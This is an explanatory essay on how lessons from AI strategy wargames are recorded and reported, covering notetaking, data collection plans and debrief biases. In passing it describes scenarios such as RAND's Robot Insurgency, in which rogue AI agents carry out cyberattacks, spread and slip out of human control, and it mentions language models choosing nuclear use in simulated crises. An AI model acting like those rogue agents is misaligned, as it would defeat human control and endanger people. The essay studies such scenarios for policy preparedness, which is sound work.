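# How lessons are drawn, recorded and reported from strategic games about AI

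## How a strategic game is run and how a claim comes out of it

A strategic game is a structured exercise in which people play roles and make decisions in an invented situation. Armed forces call these exercises wargames, and a game that is mostly discussion around a table and fits into a day is usually called a tabletop exercise. The modern form began in Prussia in the 1820s, when two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules for a *Kriegsspiel* (literally "wargame") and the chief of the general staff introduced it to the army. There is still no single agreed definition. Under the working definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the players' decisions and the course of events must affect each other.

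Games have changed policy before. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months gaming a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected 42 ships to carry the British Army across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. One of the game's architects got the results raised in Parliament, and the army reworked its mobilization and transport plans. Staff officers could check the game's claim against a list of ships. Claims from games about AI are harder to check because they mostly concern what governments, companies or machines would do in situations nobody has faced yet.

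Three series of such games have different makers and aims. *Intelligence Rising* puts teams in charge of governments and technology companies in something like a race to advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

RAND, an American policy research organization, runs "Day After" games about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Players typically advise the US president on a crisis caused by AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarizes four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, which ends in loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI agents behind a huge cyberattack.

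The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a game in which players take roles such as the US president, China or the head of a leading AI company during a rapid rise in AI capability. In the post *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the group set out plans for an online version that it hopes millions of people will play.

### Who takes part and how a turn works

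A game starts with a sponsor, the official or organization that wants it and approves its aims. Designers write the scenario and the rules. On the day, players take their roles, alone or in teams, and a facilitator leads the run (one playing of the game from start to finish). Notetakers write down what happens and don't take part. Large military games add controllers, analysts and simulation experts, while in a small game one person may do several of these jobs.

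Someone also has to decide what the players' actions bring about, such as whether a team's cyberattack works. This is called adjudication, and the UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four ways of doing it. Adjudicators can rely on their own judgment (free adjudication), follow fixed rules and data (rigid), follow the rules but overrule them when they see reason to (semi-rigid), or go by the collective opinion of everyone present (consensual). The ministry warns that adjudicators can become a "dominant player", which does most harm where the sponsor wants to learn from the players' own decisions. In a small game the adjudicator is often the facilitator, who therefore influences the events and sometimes the later account of them.

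Turns differ from game to game. The 2019 tabletop version of Intelligence Rising had four teams, two for states and two for multinational technology companies. Each turn, a team chose at most two policy actions of any kind and divided its research effort over a "technology tree", a chart showing which AI advances open the way to which others. Teams committed to their choices without knowing what the others had chosen. The facilitator then resolved everything at once, using each team's scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. In the AI Futures exercise, a round lasts 30 minutes and represents a few months, according to Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI system and began by rolling dice.

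RAND's format is the lightest of the three. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours and play two turns, with the facilitator acting as National Security Advisor. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, they learn that a cyberattack of unknown origin has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They discuss aims and options and recommend a response to the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and have spread worldwide, and they advise the president again.

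RAND's team wrote that second turn beforehand, so the news is the same whatever the players recommended in the first. The UK Ministry of Defence uses a stricter definition of a game than this report does, taken from the McGill professor Rex Brynen, which excludes discussions where actions have no consequences. Four runs of Robot Insurgency can show what experienced people ask for and recommend in such a crisis, but not what a shutdown would lead to, because no recommendation changed what happened next.

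### Games that teach and games that answer questions

In a 1966 book for the US Naval War College, Francis McHugh advised designers to pick one main purpose, either to give commanders experience of making decisions or to give them information for making decisions. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, an essay on AI and nuclear wargames, Panda and Reddie (2026) make the same distinction between teaching and analysis. They divide analytical games into those that explore a new problem and those played many times so that researchers can draw inferences from the whole set.

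A game's purpose limits what anyone may claim from it afterwards. A teacher wants players to run into a particular problem and may adjust the game until they do; military controllers regularly steer play toward a training objective. If every class of trainees then ends up in a crisis, this result mostly reflects the lesson plan. An analyst has to let the game end differently from how the sponsor expects. A teaching game can succeed without any notes, but an analyst also has to collect enough data during play to study later.

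AI games tend to mix exploration and teaching. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say Intelligence Rising is meant both to explore plausible AI futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. They call it primarily a teaching tool, but also useful for exploration because players can try almost anything. This mix affects how to interpret the game's best-known finding. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quoted the developers as warning that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms". The game places players in conditions that resemble a race, so their racing is poor evidence that real firms will race. The rest of the finding, that firms stressed safety to governments and often neglected it internally, is more informative, since players could have raced without doing that.

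RAND's series also has a mixed purpose, combining training with producing evidence. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* page describes "hundreds of immersive simulations" that prepare policymakers and others for disruption. Rich Girven, a co-author in the series, calls preparedness a discipline to practice and, in the same piece, calls the publications part of "a growing body of evidence". The published accounts cover particular sets of runs. The Robot Insurgency account covers four, and the *Infinite Potential* report on an AI-generated virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten, with 119 participants.

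Smith and colleagues wanted to learn from the Robot Insurgency runs which issues the players were trying to make sense of, which capabilities they wished they had, and which playbooks (ready-made response plans) they thought somebody should write. A game can answer these questions because they are about the players.

### Four kinds of statement

Suppose a research institute plays one scenario four times, with four groups. This example is invented; nobody has played it. In one run, five players form the US government. In turn 1 a cyberattack cuts the power in several cities, and the intelligence staff cannot say whether a foreign state, a criminal group or an escaped AI system is responsible. In turn 2 the attack spreads, and the US team orders data centers shut down. Four sentences might later appear in print:

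- "They ordered the shutdown." This is an event.
- "This happened in 3 of 4 runs." This is a pattern.
- "They did it because they could not tell who was attacking." This is an explanation.
- "Governments will shut down data centers." This is a claim about the world.

A record made at the time is enough to establish an event in the game, but it has to be fairly exact. It should give the wording of the order and the data centers it covered, and show whether the team agreed or one confident player announced a decision and the facilitator moved on. It should also keep the order separate from its result, because "They shut down the data centers" includes a ruling by the facilitator that the order worked. Players in RAND's runs could not give such an order, since they only advise. Smith and colleagues report that players listed isolating potentially compromised data centers among their options,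 and that against the rogue AI of turn 2 they brainstormed everything from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Raising an option is also an event, but a weaker one than choosing it.

Players in all four exercises wanted to shut down potentially infected machines. Establishing this pattern requires records of all four runs and a single definition of "shutdown" applied to each, which settles whether closing one company's sites counts and whether threatening to close them does. The runs also need to be similar enough to count together, and Smith and colleagues mention that they made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action as they went along. Some of the agreement may come from the script, because their outline of turn 1 already has the government considering a shutdown of digital systems.

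A fair coin lands heads at least three times in four throws 31 percent of the time, so a result of 3 out of 4 is not enough to distinguish a strong tendency from an even chance. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a single run can give false lessons and recommends several games, perhaps with different players, scenarios or starting conditions. Varying the games is a good way to test whether a pattern holds up, though it makes a simple count of results harder to interpret.

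Explaining a decision requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. In the invented series, none of the four groups knew who the attacker was, so uncertainty about the attacker cannot explain why three groups shut down their data centers and one did not, though it may have influenced all of them. The players' own reasons help, and Panda and Reddie call the debrief (the discussion held after play) analytically essential because players can explain the logic of their decisions there. But people also tidy up their reasons afterwards, so what they said before the decision is better evidence than what they said after it. A second set of runs in which the teams know who is attacking would be better evidence still. If those teams also shut down the data centers, that would weaken the claim that uncertainty caused the shutdowns.

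RAND's runs illustrate the difficulty. Smith and colleagues found that the players' preferred responses depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Yet the players considered isolating suspect data centers a "no-regret" response, worth making whoever the attacker was, so a team that did this without knowing the attacker might well have done the same if it had known. Comparing the two turns doesn't settle the matter either. The players learn the attacker's identity in turn 2, but by then the attack has also spread across the world, and either change could explain a different response. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players might be given the ability to attribute the attack quickly, which would come much closer to testing whether knowing the attacker changes the response.

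The claim about the world needs evidence from outside the game on whether officials have the legal power and technical means to close data centers, and on what they have done in comparable emergencies. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that a game can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable. The ministry also cites some evidence that role play forecasts decisions in conflicts better than a single expert or game theory does, but a single expert is a weak benchmark. Players in all four of RAND's exercises also doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of cyber-physical systems such as robots, vehicles and water plants.

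Who plays also matters. Smith and colleagues list 17 of their 50 participants as current or former US government officials, who made up all eleven players in one run but only one of twelve in another. Games played by AI models are even further removed from real governments. In experiments by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, three language models played out nuclear crises against each other, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. Panda and Reddie, who discuss these experiments, view the results as data about language models from which we can learn little about human leaders.

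Wording alone can turn a pattern seen in games into a claim about the world. Axios, summarizing the Intelligence Rising paper, wrote that governments which see themselves falling behind "sometimes resort to military action". Those governments were teams of players. Readers of the article can work this out because it is about a game, but someone who sees only the quoted sentence cannot.

In the invented case, a claim goes through six stages: record, debrief, analysis, tally, report and headline. The notetaker writes "US: shut down DCs". In the debrief, one player says they never knew who was attacking. Weeks later, an analyst files both the note and the remark under "uncertainty about the attacker leads to shutdown". A colleague counts three such runs out of four. In the after-action report, the written account of the runs and their lessons, the institute's researchers write that players "consistently"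 closed data centers when they could not identify an attacker. A journalist with room for one line writes that governments would shut down AI. To find out how much of that line is based on what happened in the game, an outsider needs the audit trail, the records that connect the published sentence to the original note.

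## Planning and taking notes during play

In the invented run, the notetaker wrote "US: shut down DCs" because nobody had explained what else would matter later. Designers of professional games try to prevent this by writing a data collection plan before anyone plays, listing the questions the game has to answer and the records that would answer them. In *The Data Collection and Management Plan*, the US Naval Postgraduate School, a graduate university for military officers, tells its students to build the whole game on that document. In *Data Collection for Analysis*, Appleget and Cameron write that people who aren't analysts too often design a game for the US Department of Defense and only then invite analysts to make sense of it, which they call "a recipe for disaster".

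### From the sponsor's objective to a single note

Appleget's *Basic Analytic Wargaming Course* recommends beginning with three conversations with the sponsor. In the first, the team makes sure it understands the sponsor's problem. In the second, it restates the problem in its own words, explaining every acronym and buzzword. In the third, it narrows the problem to one a game can handle, and both sides sign an agreement. The course notes that the Naval Postgraduate School used in Canberra in 2020 add a "Call Mom" test: would Mom understand the objective and why it matters?

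Next, the team splits the objective into issues, and the issues into smaller ones. Appleget tells students to look for "and", "or", commas and slashes, because these often join several questions into one. In his example, a military sponsor wants to know who its "key existing and future coalition allies and partners" are and how to work with them in the Philippines and the South China Sea. The answers may well differ between the two places, and between existing and future partners. When an issue can't be split further, Appleget calls it an essential question.

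Suppose the research institute in the invented case wants to find out whether governments would shut down AI in a crisis and whether that would work. These are two questions, and a game can help with only the first. That question is still too broad for a notetaker to answer, because "governments" covers several teams and "shut down AI" could mean switching off one model, closing one company's sites or cutting the power to every large data center in the country. After an hour of narrowing it down, the institute might have a much smaller question that a notetaker can answer, such as "What exactly did the US team order in turn 2?"

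Each essential question then gets one or more measures, and each measure breaks down into data elements, the single facts that collectors record. The school's usual example is casualties, which split into losses on each side, then into people and vehicles, and perhaps also into civilians and soldiers hit by their own side. In a discussion game the measures are seldom numbers, and collectors mostly record opinions and judgments. For the order in turn 2, the measure could be how far it reached, and the data elements would be its wording, the sites it covered and the time it took effect.

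The team keeps all this in a spreadsheet, with columns running from issue to data element. Further columns list the scripted event that will raise the question, the players who need to be there, the information they will need, the method of adjudication, and when and where a collector should watch. Filling in these columns helps the team see whether the game can produce the data. If no company in the invented scenario ever refuses to switch off its servers, the institute will learn nothing about how a government team handles a refusal. The school therefore has designers check each question against the list of scripted events. During play, the same spreadsheet works as a checklist. When an expected issue doesn't come up, the facilitator can raise it later or accept that the run will give no evidence on it.

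The plan also covers what the players hear. The Naval Postgraduate School distinguishes the data players need at the start, the feedback they get on their decisions, and the data for analysis, though some of the feedback usually belongs in the analysis too. In its example of a game that tests new sensors, the game team records both the true state of each force and what each side learns from its sensors. An AI game also needs a record of both what is true and what each team has been told. If the intelligence staff tell the US team at 2:10 that the evidence points to China, and the team orders the shutdown at 2:20, an analyst without the 2:10 entry could easily conclude that the team acted with no suspect in mind.

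All of this advice comes from practice. Appleget counts 129 wargames from the school's course, but neither he nor Cameron cites a comparison of games with and without such a plan. The plan can also cause notetakers to miss things, because it directs them toward what the sponsor already had in mind, and players in an open-ended game about AI will often do something else. Appleget and Cameron accept this, and say that the team cannot apply its analysis plan rigidly. An empty box at the bottom of every form, for anything that surprised the notetaker, would be an easy precaution.

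### A plan for the shutdown run

For a game that lasts an afternoon, the plan can be short. Three rows for the invented run might look like this:

| Question | What to record | Who records it | When | On what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did the players suspect when they decided? | Each player's main suspect and how sure they are; every intelligence briefing the team has heard | Players fill in the cards; the team's scribe logs the briefings | Briefings as they happen; cards in turn 2, just before the order | Suspect card; timed log |
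| What did the US team order? | Exact wording, data centers covered, who proposed it, who objected | One player writes the order; the scribe logs objections | When the team hands in the order, before the facilitator rules on it | Order form; timed log |
| What did the order bring about, and why? | The facilitator's ruling, the reason for it, and what the team then heard | A second notetaker, next to the facilitator | Right after the ruling | Ruling sheet |

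An outsider could use these records to check whether the US team closed its data centers without a suspect in mind. But collecting them can change the game. Asking players to name a suspect on a card also reminds them that they don't have one, which may affect the order they give a minute later. If the institute hands out the cards after the order, players can adjust their suspicions to fit what they've just done. It could use the cards before the order in two runs and after it in the other two, though four runs would reveal only a very large effect. Too many surveys during a game also exhaust people and pull them out of their roles, the Naval Postgraduate School warns.

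The third row is easy to leave out, because the facilitator is busy and the ruling seems like background. *Wargame Pathologies*, an essay on how military games go wrong, counts undocumented "hand waving" by controllers among the failures of analysis. If a controller decides that an attack fails and doesn't record the decision, anyone who later studies the players' next move will misunderstand it. The controller may also be wrong, either letting players do something unrealistic or stopping them from doing something realistic. An earlier set of Naval Postgraduate School notes therefore lists the facilitator's reasons for a ruling among the records to collect, even in a seminar game that relies on the facilitator's judgment alone.

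### Who writes, and on what

Even the smallest professional game needs a facilitator and a scribe, according to Appleget and Cameron, and one person doing both jobs may do neither well. For larger games they suggest, in *Preparing for the Game*, an observer or data collector with each team and another with the controllers. This matters most when teams plan behind closed doors, since their discussions would otherwise go unrecorded. They also recommend observers who "lurk in the break areas" of large games, where they often pick up critical information unavailable elsewhere. Players may think that a coffee break is outside the game, so organizers should tell them beforehand if observers will be listening.

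The scribe's main product is a gist, a running summary of the discussion. *Records and Chronology*, from the Naval Postgraduate School, treats the gist as a failsafe because so little can go wrong with it. The scribe flags important moments so that analysts can return to them after the game. Typed notes are easier to reuse in a report, but a scribe may be faster by hand and won't have a screen blocking the view of the other people. Organizers can also record audio and transcribe it automatically to get the exact wording, and the gist then helps them find the right place in the recording.

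Observer sheets make notes from several people easier to combine. *Feedback from Participants* shows one from Canadian Army Experiment 6B, which studied how a brigade exercises command and control. The observer enters codes for the context at the top, such as the paragraph number of the relevant operating procedure, then writes an observation and a recommendation in two free-text boxes below. The organizers fixed the codes before the game, so an analyst could quickly gather all the notes on a given procedure.

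This layout suits an army that wants to improve its procedures, but it suits an AI game less well because the first box is for a problem and the second for a fix, which encourages observers to judge the players rather than describe what they did. The invented institute would do better with a template that has separate spaces for the time, the action, the players' stated reason and the notetaker's own comment, and every notetaker in all four runs should use it.

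Players can also write part of the record themselves. On an order form for the shutdown run, the team would state its action in one sentence and its reason in another, and any player who disagreed would sign on a separate line. This records the players' own words before they know how things turn out. *Wargame Pathologies* repeats an observation by Professor Downes-Martin that 90 percent of a game's data is in the players' heads and vanishes unless somebody captures it immediately. The figure is surely a rule of thumb, since nobody can count such data, but it's a fair reason to collect players' reasons during play. However, order forms slow the game down and reduce five people's motives to one sentence, and players may write a more respectable reason than the one they acted on.

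Every entry needs both the clock time and the time in the story, such as "2:20 pm, turn 2, one week after the first blackout". With clock times, an analyst can put the gist, the order forms and the facilitator's rulings in one sequence and see whether a briefing came before or after a decision.

Data collectors need to see their forms before the game starts. Appleget and Cameron describe large games in which helpers join just before play and don't know the game, the analysis plan or the data collection tools. They recommend training these helpers and holding at least one rehearsal to check whether anyone has been assigned to two places at once.

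### Keeping actions, reasons and inferences apart

Suppose the scribe in the shutdown run writes: "Team closed the data centers because it didn't know who was attacking." It looks like a good note, and better than "US: shut down DCs". But it mixes something the team did with something a player said and something the scribe concluded. Written separately, the same moment might look like this:

- **Action:** 2:20 pm, turn 2. The team orders every commercial data center in the affected states to disconnect from the internet (order form 3).
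- **Stated reason:** 2:17 pm, the player in the role of Homeland Security secretary: "We can't tell which ones are clean."
- **Notetaker's inference:** The team seems worried that it doesn't know who the attacker is.

Anyone who reads the second version can see that the inference doesn't follow, because the player was talking about which machines were infected, not who had attacked. Readers of the single-sentence version can't see this mistake, and it would go straight into the institute's explanation of why governments shut down data centers.

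The three entries also deserve different amounts of trust. An analyst can check the action against the order form. The stated reason is good evidence of what one player said at 2:17, but that player was trying to persuade four others and may have picked the argument most likely to work on them. The inference is useful because the notetaker saw who hesitated and who looked relieved, but it must remain recognizable as the notetaker's opinion. The Naval Postgraduate School warns that observers who believe they know the subject better than the players may record their own idea of what was right instead of what they saw.

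Players sometimes make decisions for reasons unrelated to the scenario. The school gives the example of players who choose a course of action because the command software has broken down, while an observer who doesn't know about the fault writes a misleading account of their thinking. In a tabletop exercise the equivalent is usually time pressure. A team with two minutes left may choose whatever is already on the whiteboard, and the analyst has a chance to notice this if the scribe recorded how much time remained.

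What counts as an action depends on the kind of game. In *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook*, a guide for staff at the US Army War College, Markley (2015) asks analysts to record players' decisions, the reasons for them and the results of adjudication when moves have consequences. In discussion games, analysts record the main arguments for and against each position. RAND's players only advise the president, which makes theirs a discussion game, so a useful record of a RAND run would need to include the arguments against a recommendation as well as the recommendation.

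### Where the record breaks

If the US team splits into two huddles, its scribe can follow only one, and the notes may show only the result of a private deal made with another team in the corridor. The Naval Postgraduate School makes the facilitator responsible for filling these gaps, either by having players repeat their points or by giving the scribe a summary. The notes should label any such summary as the facilitator's account, because the scribe didn't hear the conversation.

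Even a scribe who can hear the discussion can easily write a summary that mostly reflects the dominant speaker's view. If a former official argues for the shutdown for ten minutes, one player agrees and three say nothing, a scribe short of time may write "team agreed". The three silent players may have agreed, or they may have given up. The order form has a signature line where they can record dissent, but a player who wouldn't speak up may not sign either.

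Other notes fail because nobody can interpret them later. "DCs" probably means data centers, but in a game about a cyberattack it could also mean domain controllers, the servers that check logins on a company network. The school advises scribes to use codes everyone knows or to stay available to translate them, which assumes they will remember what the codes mean. It also warns that a scribe who doesn't follow the jargon may miss a critical point or record it misleadingly. This is a particular risk in AI games because they bring together people from different fields. When an engineer proposes to "delete the weights", a scribe with a background in diplomacy may not realize that this means destroying the trained model itself, which goes much further than turning off the computers it runs on.

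Scribes also get bored, and their notes get worse as the hours pass, so the school recommends taking turns. *Analyze and Report Phase*, a guide to the end of a wargame project, recommends reviewing the data during the game, while whoever wrote an unreadable sheet is still there to explain it.

Games often take longer than planned, and some end before they have produced the data the organizers wanted. The Naval Postgraduate School expects a disciplined team to track what is still missing and adjust the game to collect the most important data first. Interviews and surveys can fill some gaps, as long as players complete them before leaving, because people are slow to return forms from home. An early end can also distort a count across runs. Suppose three of the institute's four groups order a shutdown and the fourth runs out of time before deciding. If the fourth scribe writes "no shutdown",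 the institute will report three out of four. The accurate entry, "no decision reached", would give three out of three, with one run missing.

An accurate record can still mislead if the players behaved differently because people were watching. The Naval Postgraduate School cautions that observers who walk around with clipboards and keep their notes secret can look like examiners. According to *Wargame Pathologies*, players often change their behavior if they think officials from their own service or agency are in the room. Markley limits observers to two per team, partly to reduce their influence on play. In an AI game, an employee of an AI company might have to decide whether to report a dangerous model while a regulator watches. Better notes can't prevent this problem, but a list of who was present would alert readers to the possibility.

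Nobody seems to know how common any of these failures are. The lists come from people with long experience of running games and give no rates. No published study appears to have compared notes taken independently by several people at the same strategic game. The institute could do this cheaply by putting two scribes in the US team's room, keeping them from conferring, and counting how many orders, objections and reasons appear in both sets of notes. The scribes would probably agree more about orders than about reasons. The size of the difference would help readers judge how far to trust an explanation that rests on one scribe's notes.

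### What a non-attribution rule protects and removes

Many organizers promise that nobody will link what players say to their names. At the US Army War College, this non-attribution rule applies unless the sponsor cancels it. Markley writes that participants may not attribute a comment to another participant, and the report may not attribute it to a person or that person's organization. The report usually lists the players and their employers, but a player can ask to be left off.

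The rule protects people who say things their employers wouldn't like. According to *Wargame Pathologies*, most professional military games have such a rule because players may hold back if they know that certain audiences will read the report. For example, an employee of an AI company might say during the shutdown run, "We'd keep this quiet for a week." The institute would want to know this, but the employee probably wouldn't say it on the record. So the notes probably include some remarks that would be missing without the rule.

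In exchange, readers lose the speaker's background. "Players doubted that a shutdown was possible" is stronger evidence if the doubters run power grids than if they are lawyers making a guess. Readers also can't tell whether four people raised the doubt or one person raised it four times. And they can't see that a player argued against a shutdown in turn 1 and for it in turn 2, although such a change of mind may be the most informative event in the run.

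Broad labels such as "a former official" restore part of the information about who spoke, but they work badly in small games. In the RAND run with just one current or former official at the table, this label would have identified that player. Codes work better for the notes themselves. If the scribe writes "P3" for the same player throughout, and the institute keeps the list of names somewhere else, analysts can follow that player's remarks from turn to turn and report that one player raised a concern twice. The scribe has to use the codes from the start, because nobody can reliably work out weeks later who said what. Codes protect players from strangers more than from colleagues, who may recognize a familiar argument.

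Recordings raise the same conflict more sharply. The War College makes audio recordings of most of its games, which analysts can use to check quotations against what players said. Where the non-attribution rule applies, the college destroys the recording once it has released the report. If a reader later doubts that players "consistently" wanted a shutdown, the college can go back to its notes, but it can no longer check them against the recording.

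## Debriefs, questionnaires and interviews after play

After play, the players can tell the organizers things that notetakers could not see, such as what they expected an order to achieve. Most organizers ask for this in a debrief, which soldiers also call a hot wash or an after-action review. Some add questionnaires or interviews.

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s. *Enhancing your practice*, a guide to debriefing for radiologists, traces the review to two army experiences. During World War II, army historians interviewed soldiers right after battle to get an accurate account. Senior officers also used to lecture units on their mistakes, which the army concluded did more harm than good. In the new format, the leader asked open questions and the soldiers criticized their own performance. The review thus took a method for getting an accurate record and used it to improve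 units. Most research on debriefs is also about improving performance, but organizers of AI games mostly need the record.

### How a debrief runs

*Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*, which reviews methods from aviation, firefighting and other risky work, lists the four questions of the usual review in order: what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why the two differed, and what people can learn from it. Central War Gaming Blog's *A Guide to the After Action Review Process* (2020) sets strict rules for answering them. The most senior leader describes the original plan in five minutes or less, without mentioning what happened later. Then the leaders stay silent while everyone else says, one at a time, what happened but not why. The group discusses the reasons next, with the leaders speaking last, and then proposes fixes. A moderator, preferably from outside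 the team, interrupts anyone who breaks the rules, and somebody writes everything down where the whole room can see it.

In the invented shutdown run, the facilitator might start by asking the US team what it expected from disconnecting the data centers. One player wanted to stop the attack, and another only wanted to buy time. The facilitator then reads the log aloud. The team gave the order at 2:20, and five minutes later the facilitator ruled that the attack had slowed but several hospitals had lost their patient records. Once everyone accepts this sequence, the group discusses why nobody thought of the hospitals and what a government could do about them in advance. Asking about expectations separately shows that two players wanted different things from the same order, which the order form doesn't record.

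An army unit can compare events with a written plan, but players in an AI game rarely have one. The question "what was supposed to happen?" therefore becomes "what did you expect?", and players answer it already knowing the result. In its last step, the blog assigns each fix to a named person who has to agree to it, but lets one-off games skip this. The lessons of an AI game usually go to readers who weren't there, so somebody has to write them down in enough detail for those readers to understand. The Naval Postgraduate School warns that people used to training reviews forget this, because in training it's often enough that the players leave with a good understanding.

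### Other ways of asking

An open discussion is quick and lets players correct each other, but the Naval Postgraduate School describes participants who use it to talk about favorite topics that were never part of the game. This is a real risk in games about AI, since many players arrive with firm views. Anything they say in a debrief can be recorded as a lesson from play, even if they would have said the same thing before playing.

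Players can write down their answers before anyone speaks. Five minutes is enough for three open questions, such as which decision mattered most, what the player expected from it, and what they would advise now. The school generally prefers open questions to multiple choice in small games, because play often takes a direction the organizers didn't anticipate. If the institute prepares ten questions about China and the players spend the afternoon on hospitals and power grids, they will have to guess what the questions mean, and their answers may be misleading. The school also recommends testing a questionnaire on people with backgrounds like the players'.

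Teams that kept secrets from each other may need separate debriefs. A company team that hid a dangerous model from the regulator will probably explain itself more freely without the regulator in the room. But each team knows only part of what happened, and Central War Gaming Blog recommends that both sides attend both reviews. The institute could debrief each team alone for ten minutes, then bring everyone together. The separate debriefs would come first because a team that has heard the other side's secrets can't reliably say what it believed before learning them.

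Interviews are a good place to ask "why?", which players get tired of hearing in a group. The Naval Postgraduate School suggests one-on-one interviews after the review, or possibly before it. It asks interviewers to separate a player's specialist knowledge from their opinions, and to ask what knowledge lies behind each opinion. If a former grid engineer says that a shutdown would fail, the interviewer should ask which step would fail. The school also suggests inviting players to propose a question for the interviewer to put to the others. People sometimes say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, and if the interview is held weeks later, their answers also reflect whatever they have read or discussed since, including other players' essays.

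At the end of turn 2 in RAND's exercises, the facilitator asks players to evaluate their first responses. In some runs players also "backcast", starting from the outcome and working out what could have prevented it or reduced the damage. Backcasting suits the aims of Smith and colleagues because people absorbed in a crisis rarely think about what someone should have built two years earlier. The weakness of backcasting is that players take the scenario's chain of events as given. In Robot Insurgency, they can suggest what would have stopped the AI agents from spreading, but their suggestions are no evidence that agents would spread this way.

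### What players can report

A debrief is good evidence of what players noticed, what they believed by the end, and what they now recommend. In the invented run, one player says they never knew who was attacking. If the log records that the intelligence staff told the team at 2:10 that the evidence pointed to China, the player may have missed the briefing or not believed it. Either would be worth knowing, because someone who read only the log might conclude that the team had a suspect.

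Players may recommend a plan without being confident that it would work. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, but many also thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they did in the scenario.

Players also comment on the real world, and these comments are only as good as their knowledge of it. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a crisis exercise about a possible loss of control at an AI lab. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the institute's account of the exercise, quotes an attendee, Peter Huang, who said that no plan or manual existed for reacting to such events and that it seemed impossible to develop a plan that would cover them all. Someone could check the first claim by asking the agencies involved, but the second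 is an opinion. The institute concludes that the simulation "made one thing clear", that current crisis response models may not be equipped for threats as fast and ambiguous as these. The exercise can show that attendees came to think so, but the conclusion also needs a comparison with the government's actual plans, which the account doesn't offer.

### How memory and discussion distort the answers

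Psychologists have studied several of the relevant errors in the laboratory. None of the experiments below used a strategic game, so they suggest which errors to expect in a debrief but not their size.

Hindsight is the most obvious problem. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of situations such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and asked how likely several outcomes had been. People who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than people who had not been told, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. RAND's players learn in turn 2 that AI agents carried out the attack. When they look back on turn 1, the evidence for a rogue AI will probably seem stronger than it did at the time, and they may blame themselves for missing it. The best remedy is a record made before players learn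 who was responsible, like the suspect cards in the institute's data collection plan. Without one, the facilitator can at least read out what the players knew in turn 1 before asking them to judge their decision.

A bad result can also end the discussion too early. The Naval Postgraduate School notes that players see little point in explaining an action that obviously turned out badly, since everyone agrees they should have done something else. But the analyst needs the explanation, because the reasoning may have been sound and the result bad luck. In the shutdown run, the hospitals lost their records because the facilitator ruled that they did. Another facilitator might have ruled differently, and the same order would then have looked wise.

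Even sincere players may not know why they acted. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Players who closed the data centers because that option was already on the whiteboard may likewise give a respectable strategic reason afterwards, and believe it. Asking more "why" questions won't help much. Questions about the sequence of events, such as "talk me through it" (an example from the review of safety methods), are safer, and remarks recorded before the decision are better still.

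The first person to speak can change what the others remember. In *Memory Conformity* (2003), Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan showed pairs of people videos of the same event, filmed from different angles so that each person saw details the other couldn't. After the pairs talked, 71 percent of participants reported at least one detail they had only heard about. A debrief often opens with the facilitator's quick summary of the game. If the facilitator says "so, you panicked and pulled the plug", later speakers will probably explain why they panicked, even if they were calm. Players should therefore write their answers before the summary too.

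Players can also feel pressure to agree. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines, an easy task, after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. About a third of the answers followed the actors, but far fewer did when participants wrote their answers privately. Central War Gaming Blog advises going around the table and asking each person in turn. This helps quiet people speak, but it also puts the last speakers in much the same position as Asch's participants. Debrief questions are harder than Asch's, though, so a player who changes their mind after hearing a colleague may have learned something. If players write down their answers before and after the discussion, an analyst can see who changed their mind, but not whether the argument or the pressure caused it.

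Rank makes all of this worse. In one of RAND's four runs, a single current or former principal (an official of the most senior rank) sat with one government staff member and twelve analysts, two of them junior. A junior analyst who thinks the principal misread the crisis has little reason to say so. This is why the blog has leaders speak last, although in a small room everyone usually knows the leader's view by then. Interviewers can be deferential too, and the Naval Postgraduate School mentions some who won't ask a general about an obvious mistake. It helps if nobody's career depends on the answers. A firefighter quoted in the safety review valued after-action reviews for the chance "to say something without retribution". A non-attribution rule gives players the same chance.

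Organizers can also use the debrief to test their own conclusions. *Analyze and Report Phase* recommends showing players the emerging insights and collecting their reactions, including contradictory ones based only on opinion. It also proposes separate headings in the final report for supported insights, ideas that need more study, and unsupported assertions. Asking players whether a conclusion looks right isn't a strong test, because they are tired, they may like the organizers, and the conclusion has already been written up. It is better to ask them what the organizers got wrong.

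All of these precautions take time. In a two-hour RAND exercise, ten minutes of writing before each discussion would take up a noticeable share of the game. If there is time for only one precaution, written answers before the facilitator's summary are probably the best choice, because they weaken the influence of the first speaker, the boss and the majority. They don't help with hindsight bias, which starts as soon as players learn the outcome.

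### What the research on debriefing measures

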